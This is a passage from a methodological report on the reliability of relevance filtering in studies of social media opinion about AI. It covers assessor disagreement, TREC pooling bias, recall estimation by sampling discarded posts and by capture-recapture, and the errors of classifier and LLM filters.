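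| | Chinese | Persian | Russian |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Judgments compared | 9,143 | 5,969 | 6,074 |
| Relevant, official assessor | 637 | 90 | 356 |
| Relevant, second assessor | 396 | 47 | 325 |
| Relevant, both | 300 | 11 | 193 |
| Overlap | 41% | 9% | 40% |
| Kappa | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| Rank correlation, first 20 results | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Rank correlation, recall in first 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

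The rank correlation, Kendall's τ (tau), is the share of pairs of systems that stay in the same order under both assessors, minus the share that swap. A τ of 0.83 means about 9% of pairs swapped. For Persian, the assessors agreed on only 11 of the 126 documents that either of them called relevant, yet only about 18% of pairs swapped when systems were ranked by their score for the first 20 results. Lawrie and colleagues concluded that a different assessor might not change the order of the systems much, although they noted that chance could affect results from 28 topic-language pairs more than those from a full evaluation.

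Recall, the measure that matters most when collecting a dataset, was less stable in two of the three languages. For Russian, about 23% of pairs swapped.

Much of the disagreement concerned documents of marginal value. The assessors used four grades, including "not that valuable" for documents whose information belonged, for example, only in a report's footnote. The official assessors gave this grade to 855 Persian documents, and the second assessor judged 804 of those not relevant. The evaluation treated both grades as not relevant, which hid this disagreement. If it had counted "not that valuable" documents as relevant, the official assessors would have found 945 relevant Persian documents and the second assessor only 103. Passing mentions of AI are similar, because a small change in the relevance rule can add or remove many posts.

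Other research found limits to the stability of rankings. Demeester, Aly and colleagues review this research in *Predicting Relevance based on Assessor Disagreement* (2015) and explain that the early experiments used yes-or-no judgments. Bailey and colleagues (2008) showed that differences in assessors' tasks and expertise significantly affect comparisons between search engines. Carterette and Soboroff (2010) showed that disagreement also affects comparisons based on graded relevance, and described types of assessors with consistent habits, such as unenthusiastic, pessimistic and lazy ones. According to Demeester and colleagues, these effects are especially relevant when researchers replace trained, supervised assessors with poorly trained ones who work alone, as in crowdsourcing.

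The review also covers a 2009 study by Turpin and colleagues, which found that a system's measured effectiveness depended on what information assessors had when they judged relevance. Coders who label social media replies would likewise judge some of them differently depending on whether they see the post being replied to.

### Why stable rankings do not make a percentage reliable

The case for relying on one assessor per topic depends on three premises: only the order of the systems matters, disagreement does not favor any particular system, and the results are averages over many topics. These are reasonable for comparing search engines, but each fails or may fail when a study estimates what share of posts about AI are negative.

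Only the order of the scores matters when comparing systems, and a strict assessor can change every score without changing which system is best. In a related test, Lawrie and colleagues therefore treat changes in the scores as negligible if the order stays the same. An opinion study, however, reports the score itself. In the Chinese judgments, the official assessors found 7.0% of the documents relevant and the second assessor found 4.3%. The systems kept nearly the same order, but the two estimates of how much relevant material there was were quite different.

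A strict assessor rejects borderline documents no matter which search system found them, so the systems' scores tend to fall together. The equivalent assumption for an opinion study is that disputed posts are as negative as the posts everyone agrees are relevant, but there is no general reason to expect this. If a disputed post mentions AI only in passing, its tone often comes from its real subject, such as a failed job application. The disputed posts could therefore be more or less negative than the rest, and a researcher can find out only by reading them.

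**Results are averages over many topics.** Lawrie and colleagues state that researchers generally think at least 40 topics are necessary to compare systems fairly. If different assessors judge the topics, one assessor's strictness partly offsets another's leniency. Suppose an assessor's habits typically move the result for one topic by 6 points in either direction. Averaging over 40 topics with independent assessors would reduce the typical error to 6 / √40, or about 1 point. An opinion study has only one topic, so the 6-point error remains however many posts it collects.

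Adding coders reduces the effect of any one coder's habits, but it doesn't correct a poorly chosen criterion. Ten coders who all follow an instruction to exclude passing mentions will exclude them, even if the study should have included them.

### Comparing groups under one criterion

Comparisons between groups are closer to what TREC does, because a researcher who wants to know whether professors or law students are more critical of AI doesn't need to know exactly how critical either group is. As with other filter errors, a shift that is equal for both groups cancels out. The comparison still depends on an assumption about disputed posts, but a weaker one. These posts can be more or less negative than the others, as long as they affect both groups equally.

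Suppose that 45% of professors' posts and 50% of law students' posts are negative under a strict criterion. A lenient criterion also includes disputed posts, 20% of which are negative in both groups.

| Criterion | Professors | Law students |
|---|---:|---:|
| Strict | 45% | 50% |
| Lenient, with disputed posts making up 20% of each group's posts | 40% | 44% |
| Lenient, with disputed posts making up 5% of professors' posts and 40% of law students' | 44% | 38% |

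When both groups have the same share of disputed posts, law students remain more critical and the gap shrinks by only 1 point. When the shares differ as much as in the last row, professors appear more critical. Real forums may differ this much, since Yüce and colleagues' relevance check removed a far larger share of matches on r/LawSchool than on r/Professors. Those removals reflect the model's judgments rather than disagreement among people, but borderline posts are probably also more common where people often use AI terms in other senses.

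Researchers can test this by having two coders label a sample from each group, then comparing the groups on how often the coders disagree and how negative the disputed posts are. The 583 posts from the education forums were sampled by topic and half-year, so comparing forums would need a new sample.

Lai and colleagues studied Weibo posts from January 2023 to August 2024 under a single relevance criterion. Over that period, the share of posts about work and productivity fell by 8 percentage points as attention shifted toward education and emotional interaction. With the mix of topics and search terms held constant, they estimated that the share of negative posts rose by 0.32 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.82 to 2.47), so they found no clear change in attitude. A different criterion might have given a very different negative share in every month but the same conclusion about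 the trend. That conclusion could still be wrong if the posts that the criterion excluded became more or less negative over time.

### Agreement between coders in other datasets

*Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* reports a kappa of 0.847 for relevance, twice the figure for the education forums. This measures agreement between the paper's first author and GPT-4, so it doesn't show whether another person would have judged relevance the same way. Separately, the first author, a senior author and GPT-4 labeled 100 posts for opinions and themes. The two people had an average kappa of 0.42, while the first author and GPT-4 had 0.61. Judging opinions is probably harder than judging relevance, but the result shows that a person can agree with a model more than with a colleague.

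GPT-4 marked 66.7% of the 150 posts used to check relevance as relevant, but only 36.3% of all 10,435 search results. In a random sample of 150, chance would normally account for a difference of up to about 8 points, but this difference is 30 points. Either the sample was not typical of the search results or the model behaved differently on the full set.

GPT-4's precision was 96% on the sample, but precision falls when more of the posts are irrelevant. If GPT-4 made the same kinds of errors at the same rates on the full set, its precision there would be about 85%. The maximum bias from this step would rise from about 6 percentage points to about 15, but kappa would hardly change, at about 0.83. These estimates are rough because the sample contained only four false positives, but they show that kappa can be high at quite different levels of precision.

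Two people independently labeled the first 700 Weibo posts, with a kappa of 0.693, and Lai and colleagues then settled the disagreements. The classifier's published results imply a kappa of about 0.64 with the final labels on the 280 test posts. The comparison is loose because the two sets of posts were different, but the classifier seems to have disagreed with the labels only slightly more than the two people disagreed with each other. Some of the 29% of kept posts that count as irrelevant may therefore be borderline cases that people would also dispute. A clearer criterion might reduce this error more than a better classifier would.

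Raters disagreed less in a dataset on a different subject, where relevance is easier to judge. Hemmatian, Hadjarab and colleagues (2026), in *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)*, collected more than 527 million Reddit posts relevant to social group distinctions such as race, age and sexuality. Two raters checked 700 comments that had passed the filters. The share judged irrelevant was 3.3% if one rater's approval was enough for a comment to count as relevant, and 6.1% if both had to approve. The raters disagreed about only 20 comments (2.9%), so the choice of rule could move a measured opinion by at most about 3 points, compared with 19 points in the education sample.

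The closer agreement has two likely causes. Several rounds of filtering had already removed many doubtful comments before the raters saw them. Much of the filtering also concerned what a word meant, such as whether "black" referred to race or to a chess piece, which is usually easier to judge than whether a post discusses AI substantively enough.

Kappa can make such a result look worse than it is. For the comments about age, the raters agreed on 98 out of 100, but kappa was zero because one rater rejected two comments that the other accepted. Raw agreement can make a result look better than it is. The assessors of the Persian documents agreed 98% of the time, almost entirely because they rejected the same irrelevant documents, but they disagreed about 115 of the 126 that at least one of them accepted. For an opinion study, the share of kept posts that the coders disagree about is more useful,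 because those posts can change the result.

### Narrow and broad criteria

Two studies with different written criteria can disagree about which posts are about AI far more than two coders who share one criterion. A criterion has to specify which technologies count as AI and what a post must say about them. Lai and colleagues were strict about what a post must say, while Anthis and colleagues included an unusually wide range of technologies.

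The Weibo study included only posts that discussed AI's consequences for society, so it excluded technical specifications, financial information, and entertainment without an identifiable social consequence, as well as marketing and tutorials. Excluding marketing makes sense for a study of public opinion, since a company's praise of its own chatbot is little evidence of what the public thinks. Excluding tutorials is more debatable, because someone who teaches others to use a tool probably finds it useful.

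Many of the remaining posts are about harms, and most of these are negative. The share of negative posts was 83.0% for misinformation and deepfakes, 67.6% for fairness and ethical responsibility, and 63.8% for privacy and data security. Misinformation and deepfakes accounted for 13.35% of the dataset, so negative posts on that topic made up about 11% of it. Some of these may condemn the person who made a deepfake more than the technology. The criterion also kept many posts that were not complaints. Posts about work, productivity and industrial applications were the largest group, at 37.33% of the dataset, and most of them were neutral or informational.

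A study's scope could change the share of negative posts it reports. The study analyzed about a quarter of the posts it collected. Suppose 40% of those were negative, compared with 10% of the others. A broader study that counted every collected post as being about AI would report about 18% instead of 40%. Both figures could be correct, because the 40% describes debate about AI's effects on society and the 18% describes everything people post about AI.

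Anthis and colleagues wanted to know how people make sense of AI, so they searched widely and did not restrict the results by topic or viewpoint. Their search terms included "bot", "big data", "robot" and "recommender system", and the results covered topics from language models to robot vacuums, robot-assisted knee replacement and online abuse. This breadth suited their purpose because they were looking for the range of ideas people connect with AI and did not report a percentage for or against it. They also point out that "AI" on social media can mean the algorithm that chooses what people see, an automated account, or a system that people are discussing.

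The same texts would be a poor basis for measuring attitudes toward chatbots. A complaint about bots flooding Twitter with spam would count as a negative attitude toward AI, and an enthusiastic review of a robot vacuum would count as a positive one. Without counting these posts, nobody could tell which way they biased the overall result. Trends would also be hard to interpret because the texts begin in 2018, when more of the discussion probably concerned bots and self-driving cars. A change in sentiment after the release of ChatGPT could therefore reflect a change in what people were discussing.

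A dataset built on a broad definition of AI can still have low recall. The search list included "artificial intelligence" and "chatbot", but not "AI" as a separate word or "ChatGPT". A tweet that said only "AI is ruining art" would not match, although almost any definition would count it as an opinion about AI. A tutorial on writing better ChatGPT prompts could be missing from both datasets, because the Weibo criterion excludes tutorials and the other search list doesn't include "ChatGPT".

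## Why the number of missed posts is usually unknown

Researchers can measure a filter's precision by reading a few hundred of the posts it kept. To measure its recall, they also need to know how many relevant posts it dropped, and these are scattered among many more irrelevant ones. In the running example, 2,000 of the 990,000 discarded posts are about AI, so a coder would have to read about 500 discarded posts to find one relevant post. Researchers therefore often measure recall against relevant posts that another search has already found. This is much less work, but it usually makes recall look too high, because different searches tend to miss the same posts.

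### How pooling works

Researchers who evaluate search engines have the same problem, and at TREC they deal with it by pooling. *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (2021), an overview of a TREC project on COVID-19 research, explains why they don't judge documents at random. For most topics, relevant documents are so rare that an assessor reading a random sample within the budget should expect to find none. Search systems try to put relevant documents at the top of their lists, so the organizers look there instead:

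1. Each system ranks the documents for a topic, with the most promising first.
2. The organizers take the top documents from each list, often the first 100, and merge them into one pool without duplicates.
3. An assessor reads every document in the pool and marks it as relevant or not.
4. The organizers treat every document outside the pool as not relevant.

At TREC-8 in 1999, the organizers merged the top 100 documents for each topic from 71 runs, where a run is one system's results for all the topics. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin, 2022) reports that assessors judged 86,830 documents for 50 topics and marked 4,728 as relevant. They judged about 1,740 documents per topic, or 0.3% of a collection of about 525,000.

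Step 4 inflates recall. Suppose a collection holds 200 documents relevant to a topic, and the pool contains 120 of them. A system that returned 90 of those 120, and none of the other 80, has a true recall of 90/200, or 45%. Its measured recall is 90/120, or 75%, because the calculation leaves out the 80 relevant documents outside the pool. A researcher makes the same mistake by running three keyword lists on a Reddit archive and measuring each list's recall against everything the three found together.

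### What the pools missed

Justin Zobel examined early TREC collections in *How Reliable Are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?* (1998). According to *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007), he showed that pooling had missed many relevant documents, especially for topics that had a lot of them, so pooled collections may generally overestimate recall.

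Zobel also tested whether the missing documents made comparisons between systems unfair. For each run, he removed the relevant documents that only that run had added to the pool, then scored the run again. The scores changed by an average of 0.5% in one collection and 2.2% in another, which is less than the change from using a different assessor. Cutting the pools to the top 10 documents made the collections substantially worse, but cutting them to the top 50 did not. A pool can therefore miss many relevant documents and still allow fair comparisons, as long as the missing documents would have helped all the systems about equally.

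Buckley and colleagues found a case where the pools would have missed many relevant documents if one run had been left out. The AQUAINT collection, built in 2005, has 1,033,461 news articles, and its pools contain the top 55 documents from each of 50 runs. One run's queries used words that were common in documents assessors had already judged relevant to the same topics in an older collection, instead of relying on the wording of the topics. The run scored only slightly above the median, but about 405 of the 2,750 documents it put into the pools were relevant and had not been contributed by any of the other 49 runs. If those documents had not been in the pools, the run's score would have been 0.202 instead of 0.266.

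The other runs had missed these documents because they looked for the words in each topic's title. Most search systems rank documents containing those words first. A larger collection has more such documents, and at some point they fill all the top places, ahead of relevant documents that use different words. In AQUAINT, a title word appeared on average in 72% of the documents that assessors judged relevant, compared with 59% in an older collection half the size that used the same 50 topics. The figure was higher in AQUAINT for 48 of the 50 topics. Among the relevant documents that only the unusual run had found, the average was 53%.

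The two collections also had different assessors and kinds of documents, although Buckley and colleagues think it unlikely that these differences explain the gap. The unusual run is the stronger evidence, since it found relevant documents with fewer title words that 49 varied runs had not contributed.

Without that run, perhaps nobody would have noticed the bias. In the collections TREC built from 25 million web pages, a title word appeared on average in about 89% of the documents judged relevant. Buckley and colleagues suspect the same bias there but have only circumstantial evidence, because nearly all the runs searched by title words. Removing one run's unique documents reveals little when the other runs search in the same way. Likewise, keyword lists that all include "AI" and "ChatGPT" will select largely the same posts, and comparing them will never turn up a reply such as "mine got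 flagged too".

Finding more relevant texts doesn't necessarily help either. In *Building Reusable Test Collections*, Voorhees (2020) says that the goal is an unbiased set of relevant documents, not necessarily the largest one. She describes a topic for which one run had 98 relevant documents in its top 100. A judging method that favored whichever runs were doing well took a third of its relevant documents from that run, and fewer from the others. The same can happen with AI posts. Suppose a filter finds a random 5,000 of 10,000 relevant posts, 40% of them negative. The researcher then adds the term "AI slop", which brings in another 500 relevant posts, all negative. Recall rises from 50% to 55%, but the measured share of negative posts rises from a correct 40% to about 45%.

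### Newer search systems and old pools

Neural search systems use language models to compare texts by meaning as well as by shared words, so they might find relevant documents that older systems missed, but two tests of this had opposite results.

In *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (2020), Yilmaz, Craswell and colleagues used a TREC task with 43 queries that included both older and neural systems. They built pools from the top 10 results of about half the older runs and used them to rank the neural runs. The rank correlation with the ranking from the full pool was 0.68 for documents and 0.57 for shorter passages. It was 0.84 and 0.87 when the pools were built from half the neural runs. The number of runs may account for some of the difference, because the task had only 11 older runs but 26 or 27 neural ones.

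Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin went back to TREC-8 and took the top 50 documents from three neural runs, two runs by an established keyword method and 52 runs from 1999 that had not contributed to the original pools. These included 3,842 documents that nobody had judged, and assessors marked only 158 (4%) as relevant. For 18 of the 50 topics, they found no new relevant documents. Adding the new judgments hardly changed how the systems ranked (the rank correlation was above 0.99).

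Voorhees and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the quality of the pools. TREC-8 had deep pools from many kinds of run, including manual runs, in which people searched by hand. The manual runs were the only source of 1,131 of the relevant documents. When the researchers removed those documents and tried to recover them using the neural runs and the unpooled automatic runs, they recovered fewer than 100. Without the manual runs, about a fifth of the relevant documents would be unknown.

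Even with that fifth missing, the order of the systems stayed almost the same, with correlations of 0.98 and above. But recall estimates would have been quite inaccurate. A system that returned half of the 4,728 relevant documents, but none of the missing ones, would appear to have a recall of 63% rather than 50%. A stable ranking is therefore no evidence that a pool is complete, and Voorhees and colleagues acknowledge that only judging the whole collection could prove completeness.

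Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026) showed in *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* that rankings can still be wrong too. They had GPT-4.1 judge every document that any of 11 systems returned on four datasets. They then imitated classical pooling by leaving out one family of systems at a time and treating the documents that only that family had found as not relevant. This put 19 pairs of systems in the wrong order: 10 on a COVID-19 dataset, 8 on a set of financial questions, 1 on a set of financial documents and none on a set of general questions.

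Nelson and colleagues avoid these errors by judging the new documents whenever they add a system. But they take the order from the full pool as correct, so the method was bound to remove all 19 errors. It would miss any relevant document that none of the 11 systems returned, and such documents matter for recall.

The gaps may be larger when the meaning of a text depends on what came before it. Abbasiantaeb, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections*, studied two TREC collections in which a user asks a series of connected questions. The number of documents that only one team had retrieved grew as the conversation went on. Not all of these were relevant, but the result suggests that comparisons of filters may be less reliable for replies in a Reddit thread.

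### The recall figure for r/teenagers

Zhu's study of r/teenagers also measured recall against an incomplete set of relevant posts. A language model proposed 297 posts from June 2025 as being about AI, and people confirmed the 152 that Zhu used to test the keyword lists. The first list found only 21.7% of these. Zhu studied its errors, expanded it and scored the new list on the same 297 posts. The new list matched 142 of them, with 85.5% recall and 91.5% precision.

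The 85.5% is the share of the model's confirmed proposals that the list also matched. The calculation leaves out relevant posts that the model did not propose, just as TREC's leaves out documents outside the pool. Zhu marks the model's own recall as "not estimable", but the main text gives the 85.5% without mentioning this limit.

If the model found only 60% of the relevant posts, there were about 253 in total, and 101 of them were outside the sample. These 101 are probably less explicit than the posts the model found, so the list might match only 40% of them. The list would then have found about 170 of the 253, a recall of 67%.

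The precision figure has a similar gap because it covers only posts that the model proposed. The list would keep a post about the AI in a video game if it contained the word "AI", but the model might rightly not have proposed it, so this false positive would not be among the 297 labeled posts. By mid-2025 the list was matching roughly 400 posts a month, far more than the 142 it matched in the labeled sample. Zhu may have labeled only some of the month's candidates, but if the 297 were all that the model proposed for June, the list kept about 260 posts that nobody checked. If most of those were irrelevant, precision was far below 91.5%, and if most were about AI, the model had missed more relevant posts than it found.

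Scoring the list on the posts used to improve it also raises both figures. For example, the final list includes the misspelling "GTP", which matched one post in the sample. A term taken from a missed post will always match that post, even if it matches nothing in other months. A fairer test would have used newly labeled posts from a different month.

At this scale, even a small rate of wrongly discarded posts can greatly reduce recall. The list kept 12,324 of about 2.44 million posts. If its precision was 91.5%, about 11,300 of the kept posts were relevant, and a recall of 85.5% would mean that only about one in 1,270 discarded posts was about AI. If the rate were one in 200, recall would be 48%. Distinguishing these cases requires reading some of the discarded posts, and Zhu does not report doing so.

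### Sampling the discard pile

To estimate the number of missed posts, a researcher can draw a random sample from the discard pile and have coders count the relevant ones. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, sets out the calculation, which in the terms used here is:

missed posts ≈ size of discard pile × relevant share of the sample

In the running example, if coders read 1,000 of the 990,000 discarded posts and find 2 about AI, the estimate is 990,000 × 0.002 = 1,980 missed posts. Since the filter kept 8,000 relevant posts, estimated recall is about 80%. Both estimates happen to be almost exactly right, but the 95% confidence interval for the number of missed posts runs from about 240 to 7,100, so recall could be anywhere from 53% to 97%. If missed posts are 50 points more negative than found ones, as in the earlier example, they could bias the measured opinion by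 anywhere from 1.5 to 24 points.

The table shows how much one or two posts change the estimate. The last column gives the chance of each result if the filter actually missed 2,000 posts.

| Relevant posts among 1,000 sampled | Estimated missed posts | Estimated recall | Chance |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 13% |
| 1 | 990 | 89% | 27% |
| 2 | 1,980 | 80% | 27% |
| 3 | 2,970 | 73% | 18% |
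| 4 | 3,960 | 67% | 9% |
| 5 or more | 4,950 or more | 62% or less | 5% |

The estimate is also further off when it is too high than when it is too low. Finding two posts fewer than expected raises estimated recall by 20 points, while finding two more lowers it by 13. The average estimate here is about 82%, which is slightly too high. The bias can be much worse with small samples. In one of Webber's examples, a filter keeps 1,000 relevant documents and misses 3,000 in a discard pile of 100,000. Its true recall is 25%, but with samples of 100 kept and 100 discarded documents, the average estimate is 31%. Webber also notes that people who evaluate their own filter have an incentive to take a small sample, because it is less likely to contain a missed document.

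*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (Grossman and Cormack, 2021) criticizes how lawyers and software vendors use such samples when searching company files for evidence. Vendors often advertise a margin of error of 5 or 2 percentage points, which requires a random sample of 385 or 2,400 documents. Those margins don't apply to recall, for which the error is several times larger. In the running example, a sample of 385 discarded posts would contain no relevant posts about 46% of the time. Even with a sample of 10,000 that contained 20 relevant posts, the interval for recall would run from about 72% to 87%.

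Researchers can estimate the number of missed posts more precisely, without reading more, by sampling more heavily where missed posts are likely to be. Suppose a language model picks the 20,000 discarded posts that look most like posts about AI, and these include 1,500 of the 2,000 missed ones. Reading 500 of those 20,000 and 500 of the other 970,000, instead of 1,000 chosen at random from all the discarded posts, would reduce the typical error in the estimate from about 1,400 to about 1,000. The gain is modest because the remaining 500 missed posts are spread so thinly among the 970,000.

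Coders' mistakes also matter more than usual because relevant posts are so rare in the discard pile. If a coder wrongly marks one in every 500 irrelevant posts as relevant, a sample of 1,000 gains about two false discoveries. If the sample really contains two relevant posts, that doubles the estimated number of missed posts. Careful coders disagree about relevance far more often than that, though they probably disagree less about posts that don't mention AI. Coders who know that every post came from the discard pile may also expect to find nothing. Grossman and Cormack compare such checks to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from people who knew the answer. Mixing in posts from the kept pile, without telling coders which are which, removes the cue.

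A study that uses a chain of filters has to sample from everything that any step dropped. Grossman and Cormack give the example of a keyword search with 70% recall, a classifier with 80% and a human review with 75%, which together find only 42% of the relevant documents. A sample of the classifier's rejects would measure only the classifier's 80% recall. The sample can also help correct the measured opinion, but two missed posts are far too few to show how negative the missed posts are in general.

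### When the sample contains no missed posts

In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) did check a sample of the posts they discarded. They were looking for Reddit posts about security problems in OpenClaw, a framework for AI assistants that can use a person's files and online accounts. From more than 25,000 posts, they kept the 1,218 that two language models both marked as relevant, and people then narrowed these down to 162. They also read 200 random posts that both models had rejected, and none was relevant.

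By the formula above, the models' filtering had a recall of 100%. But finding no relevant posts in a sample of 200 shows, with 95% confidence, only that at most about 1.5% of the posts it was drawn from are relevant. Roughly 24,000 posts were not among the candidates, so the filter could have missed up to about 360 relevant ones, more than twice as many as the study found. Missing that many would make its recall 31%. The sample also excluded posts that only one of the models had marked as relevant. The filter dropped these too, and they are probably the most likely to be misses. Akhond and colleagues separately checked the combined filter on a sample that included 100 posts it had rejected, and found no misses among them.

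If 5% of the rejected posts had been relevant, a sample of 200 would almost certainly have included some, so the check does rule out a filter that fails that badly. The limit it places on the number of missed posts depends on how many posts the filter discarded. If a filter kept 8,000 relevant posts and discarded only 10,000 posts, finding no relevant posts in the sample would mean that it missed at most about 150, for a recall of at least 98%. If it discarded 990,000, the same result would allow for as many as about 14,800 missed posts and a recall as low as 35%. The filter in the running example, which misses a fifth of the relevant posts, would pass the check about two times out of three.

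### Comparing two filters

Capture-recapture offers a way to estimate the number of missed posts without reading the discard pile. Ecologists use it to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch is marked. If 10% of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about 10% of the fish in the lake. For posts, two filters take the place of the two catches, and coders confirm which of the posts each filter kept are relevant:

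total relevant posts ≈ found by filter A × found by filter B / found by both

Suppose filter A finds 8,000 relevant posts, filter B finds 5,000, and 4,500 of these are the same posts. The estimated total is 8,000 × 5,000 / 4,500 = 8,889 relevant posts, which would give filter A a recall of 90%. In the running example, the true total is 10,000 and filter A's recall is 80%.

The estimate is too low because the method assumes that each filter is equally likely to find a relevant post whether or not the other filter found it. But both filters easily find explicit posts, such as those that name ChatGPT. The table shows one way the same totals could arise.

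| | Explicit posts | Indirect posts | All posts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Relevant posts | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Found by filter A | 6,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Found by filter B | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Found by both | 4,000 | 500 | 4,500 |
| Estimated total | 6,000 | 4,000 | 8,889 |

Within each type of post, the two filters find posts independently, and the estimates are exactly right. The error comes from estimating all the types together. A researcher who could sort posts by how explicit they are could estimate each type separately and add the results. But some posts, such as a picture without text, may be impossible for either filter to find, and sorting would not add these to the estimate.

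The estimated total of relevant posts can also be too high. If filter A searches for critics' slang and filter B searches for product names, they may share few posts even when together they have found most of the discussion. The small overlap raises the estimate and makes each filter's recall look too low.

Zhu's recall of 85.5% is the share of the relevant posts found by the language model that the keyword list also found, which makes it in effect a capture-recapture estimate. Even with newly labeled posts, it would be reliable only if posts that were hard for the model to find were no harder than other posts for the list to find. Two filters that work in similar ways are unlikely to meet this condition. A person who reads through a forum's threads would make a better second filter than another keyword list, since manual searches at TREC-8 found over a thousand relevant documents that no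 automatic run had contributed.

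## Classifiers and language models as filters

Keyword searches broad enough to catch most posts about AI also return many posts about other things, so researchers often run a second filter over the results. Some train a classifier on posts that people have labeled by hand. Others give a language model a written description of what counts as relevant and ask it to judge each post. Either way, the second filter can remove false positives but can't recover posts the keywords missed, because it never receives them.

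### Scores and thresholds

A trained classifier scores each post between 0 and 1, and the researcher keeps the posts that score above a chosen threshold. Suppose an archive holds 7,500 posts about AI. The keywords match 10,000 posts, of which 6,000 are about AI.

| Threshold | Relevant posts kept | Irrelevant posts kept | Precision | Recall of the classifier | Recall of both steps |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
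| 0.3 | 5,700 | 1,600 | 78% | 95% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 5,100 | 700 | 88% | 85% | 68% |
| 0.8 | 3,900 | 200 | 95% | 65% | 52% |

Raising the threshold improves precision and lowers recall. Even a threshold of zero would leave the combined recall of the two steps at 80%, because the keywords had already missed 1,500 posts. The bias that the classifier adds can't exceed the greater of 1 − P and 1 − R, so the limit is 22 points at a threshold of 0.3, 15 points at 0.5 and 35 points at 0.8, where precision is highest.

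Lai and colleagues set the threshold of their Weibo classifier at 0.425 before they scored it on the 280 test posts. A threshold picked after seeing the test results would make the filter look better than it is. They also calibrated the scores, adjusting them so that, for example, about 70% of the posts that score 0.7 are relevant.

A language model often returns only a yes or no, so the wording of the prompt determines how strict the filter is, as a threshold would. Yüce and colleagues told Llama to reject only obvious noise, which acts like a low threshold. Jaworski and Sutton asked Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, for a confidence score with each label and kept every label that scored at least 0.2. Because this cutoff was so low, they relied on strict definitions in the prompt to limit false positives.

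### The audit of the Llama filter

Llama rejected too many records despite the instruction to keep them by default. After its first pass had covered about 34,400 records, Yüce and colleagues had an independent auditor judge 60 of them from 12 forums, 30 that Llama had kept and 30 it had rejected. The auditor used the same criterion, but Yüce and colleagues don't say whether the auditor was a person or another model.

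| | Relevant, according to the auditor | Not relevant, according to the auditor |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama kept | 29 | 1 |
| Llama rejected | 14 | 16 |

The two agreed on 45 of the 60 records, or 75%. Nearly half of Llama's rejections were wrong, compared with one in 30 of the records it kept. The 75% understates the filter's overall accuracy, because rejected records made up half the sample but a much smaller share of the whole. At these error rates, if Llama had rejected 15% of all the records it read, it would have misjudged roughly 10% of the total and had a recall of about 92%. These figures are rough, since the sample was small and deliberately included extra records from r/LawSchool.

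Llama correctly rejected all five of the sample's posts about law degrees, which the check was designed to catch. Its wrong rejections included posts about careers in AI, promotions of tools with real AI features, and posts by teaching staff that briefly mentioned AI cheating. Median sentiment was +0.13 in the topic about degrees and −0.56 in the one about enforcing misconduct rules, so losing career posts would probably make the dataset more negative, and losing complaints about cheating would probably make it less negative.

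Yüce and colleagues then ran Llama again on the rejected records, using a new prompt that described the first classifier as too strict and listed three kinds of post to restore: those about a career or degree in AI, those about AI replacing professions, and those with even one substantive sentence about AI in academic work. The word-removal test came from this second prompt. The second pass could not remove records that the first had wrongly kept, which was reasonable because the audit had found only one. The paper does not report how many records the second pass restored, or any repeat of the audit.

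A separate comparison suggests that the remaining errors were mostly of the opposite kind, irrelevant records that the filter kept. On the 583 records that two people had coded, Llama agreed with the stricter coder 84.6% of the time. Their kappa was 0.50, compared with 0.42 between the two coders. Judging from these figures, Llama rejected about 10% of the records, nearly all of which the strict coder also rejected, and kept another 16% that the strict coder would have removed. The final filter was therefore too lenient by the strict coder's standard. The lenient coder also rejected about 10% and might have found the filter about right.

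Llama read at most roughly 400 characters of each text, or about 70 words. That covers most comments, but someone writing a long post about a miserable PhD might not ask whether AI will make the degree worthless until the last paragraph. If the auditor saw the same shortened text, the audit couldn't have detected the resulting errors. It is better to take the limited text from around the search term, as Jaworski and Sutton did when they gave their model the paragraph that contained the term and two paragraphs on either side.

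### How training examples shape a classifier's errors

A trained classifier learns the criterion from labeled examples, so it tends to do badly on kinds of posts missing from those examples. The Visual Studio Code classifier, for instance, learned from 300 issues that were probably mostly recent. Choosing examples at random avoids this, but most of the labels go to irrelevant posts when relevant ones are rare. In an archive where 1% of posts are about AI, 2,200 random posts would include only about 22 relevant ones.

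Lai and colleagues labeled 700 posts and then added 1,500 more in six rounds of active learning, a method that uses the current classifier to decide which posts people should label next. They combined three kinds of example:

- Uncertain posts, which score close to the threshold, show the classifier where the boundary lies. Many are cases that people would also dispute.
- Posts that the classifier confidently calls relevant reveal mistakes such as advertisements that use the vocabulary of social debate.
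- Random posts are the only ones of the three that can include a relevant post the classifier confidently rejects, such as a sarcastic remark with none of the usual words.

The size of the random share therefore determines whether the researchers will discover a blind spot.

The mix also affects the published accuracy if the test posts come from it. Too many uncertain posts would make the classifier look worse than it is, and too many confident ones would make it look better. The published scores for the Weibo classifier imply that it kept 93 of the 280 test posts, or 33%, compared with 34% of all the posts collected. The test posts were therefore probably not very different from the rest, although the balance of easy and hard cases could still differ.

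### Rare categories

Precision falls with prevalence, so even an accurate model can produce mostly false positives when a category is rare. Jaworski and Sutton encountered this problem in annual reports by UK companies. Gemini labeled each passage that matched their keywords as describing the adoption of AI, a risk, a vendor, a harm or something more general, and they checked the labels on 474 passages. The "harm" label was for specific past incidents that AI had caused.

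| Label | True cases in the sample | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Not about AI | 165 | 93% | 97% |
| Risk | 101 | 82% | 97% |
| Vendor | 33 | 67% | 91% |
| Adoption | 147 | 57% | 97% |
| Harm | 0 | 0% | cannot be calculated |

The model was good at the basic relevance decision, recognizing 97% of the passages that weren't about AI. But all 40 of its harm labels were wrong. The sample contained no cases of real harm, so it couldn't show whether the model would recognize one.

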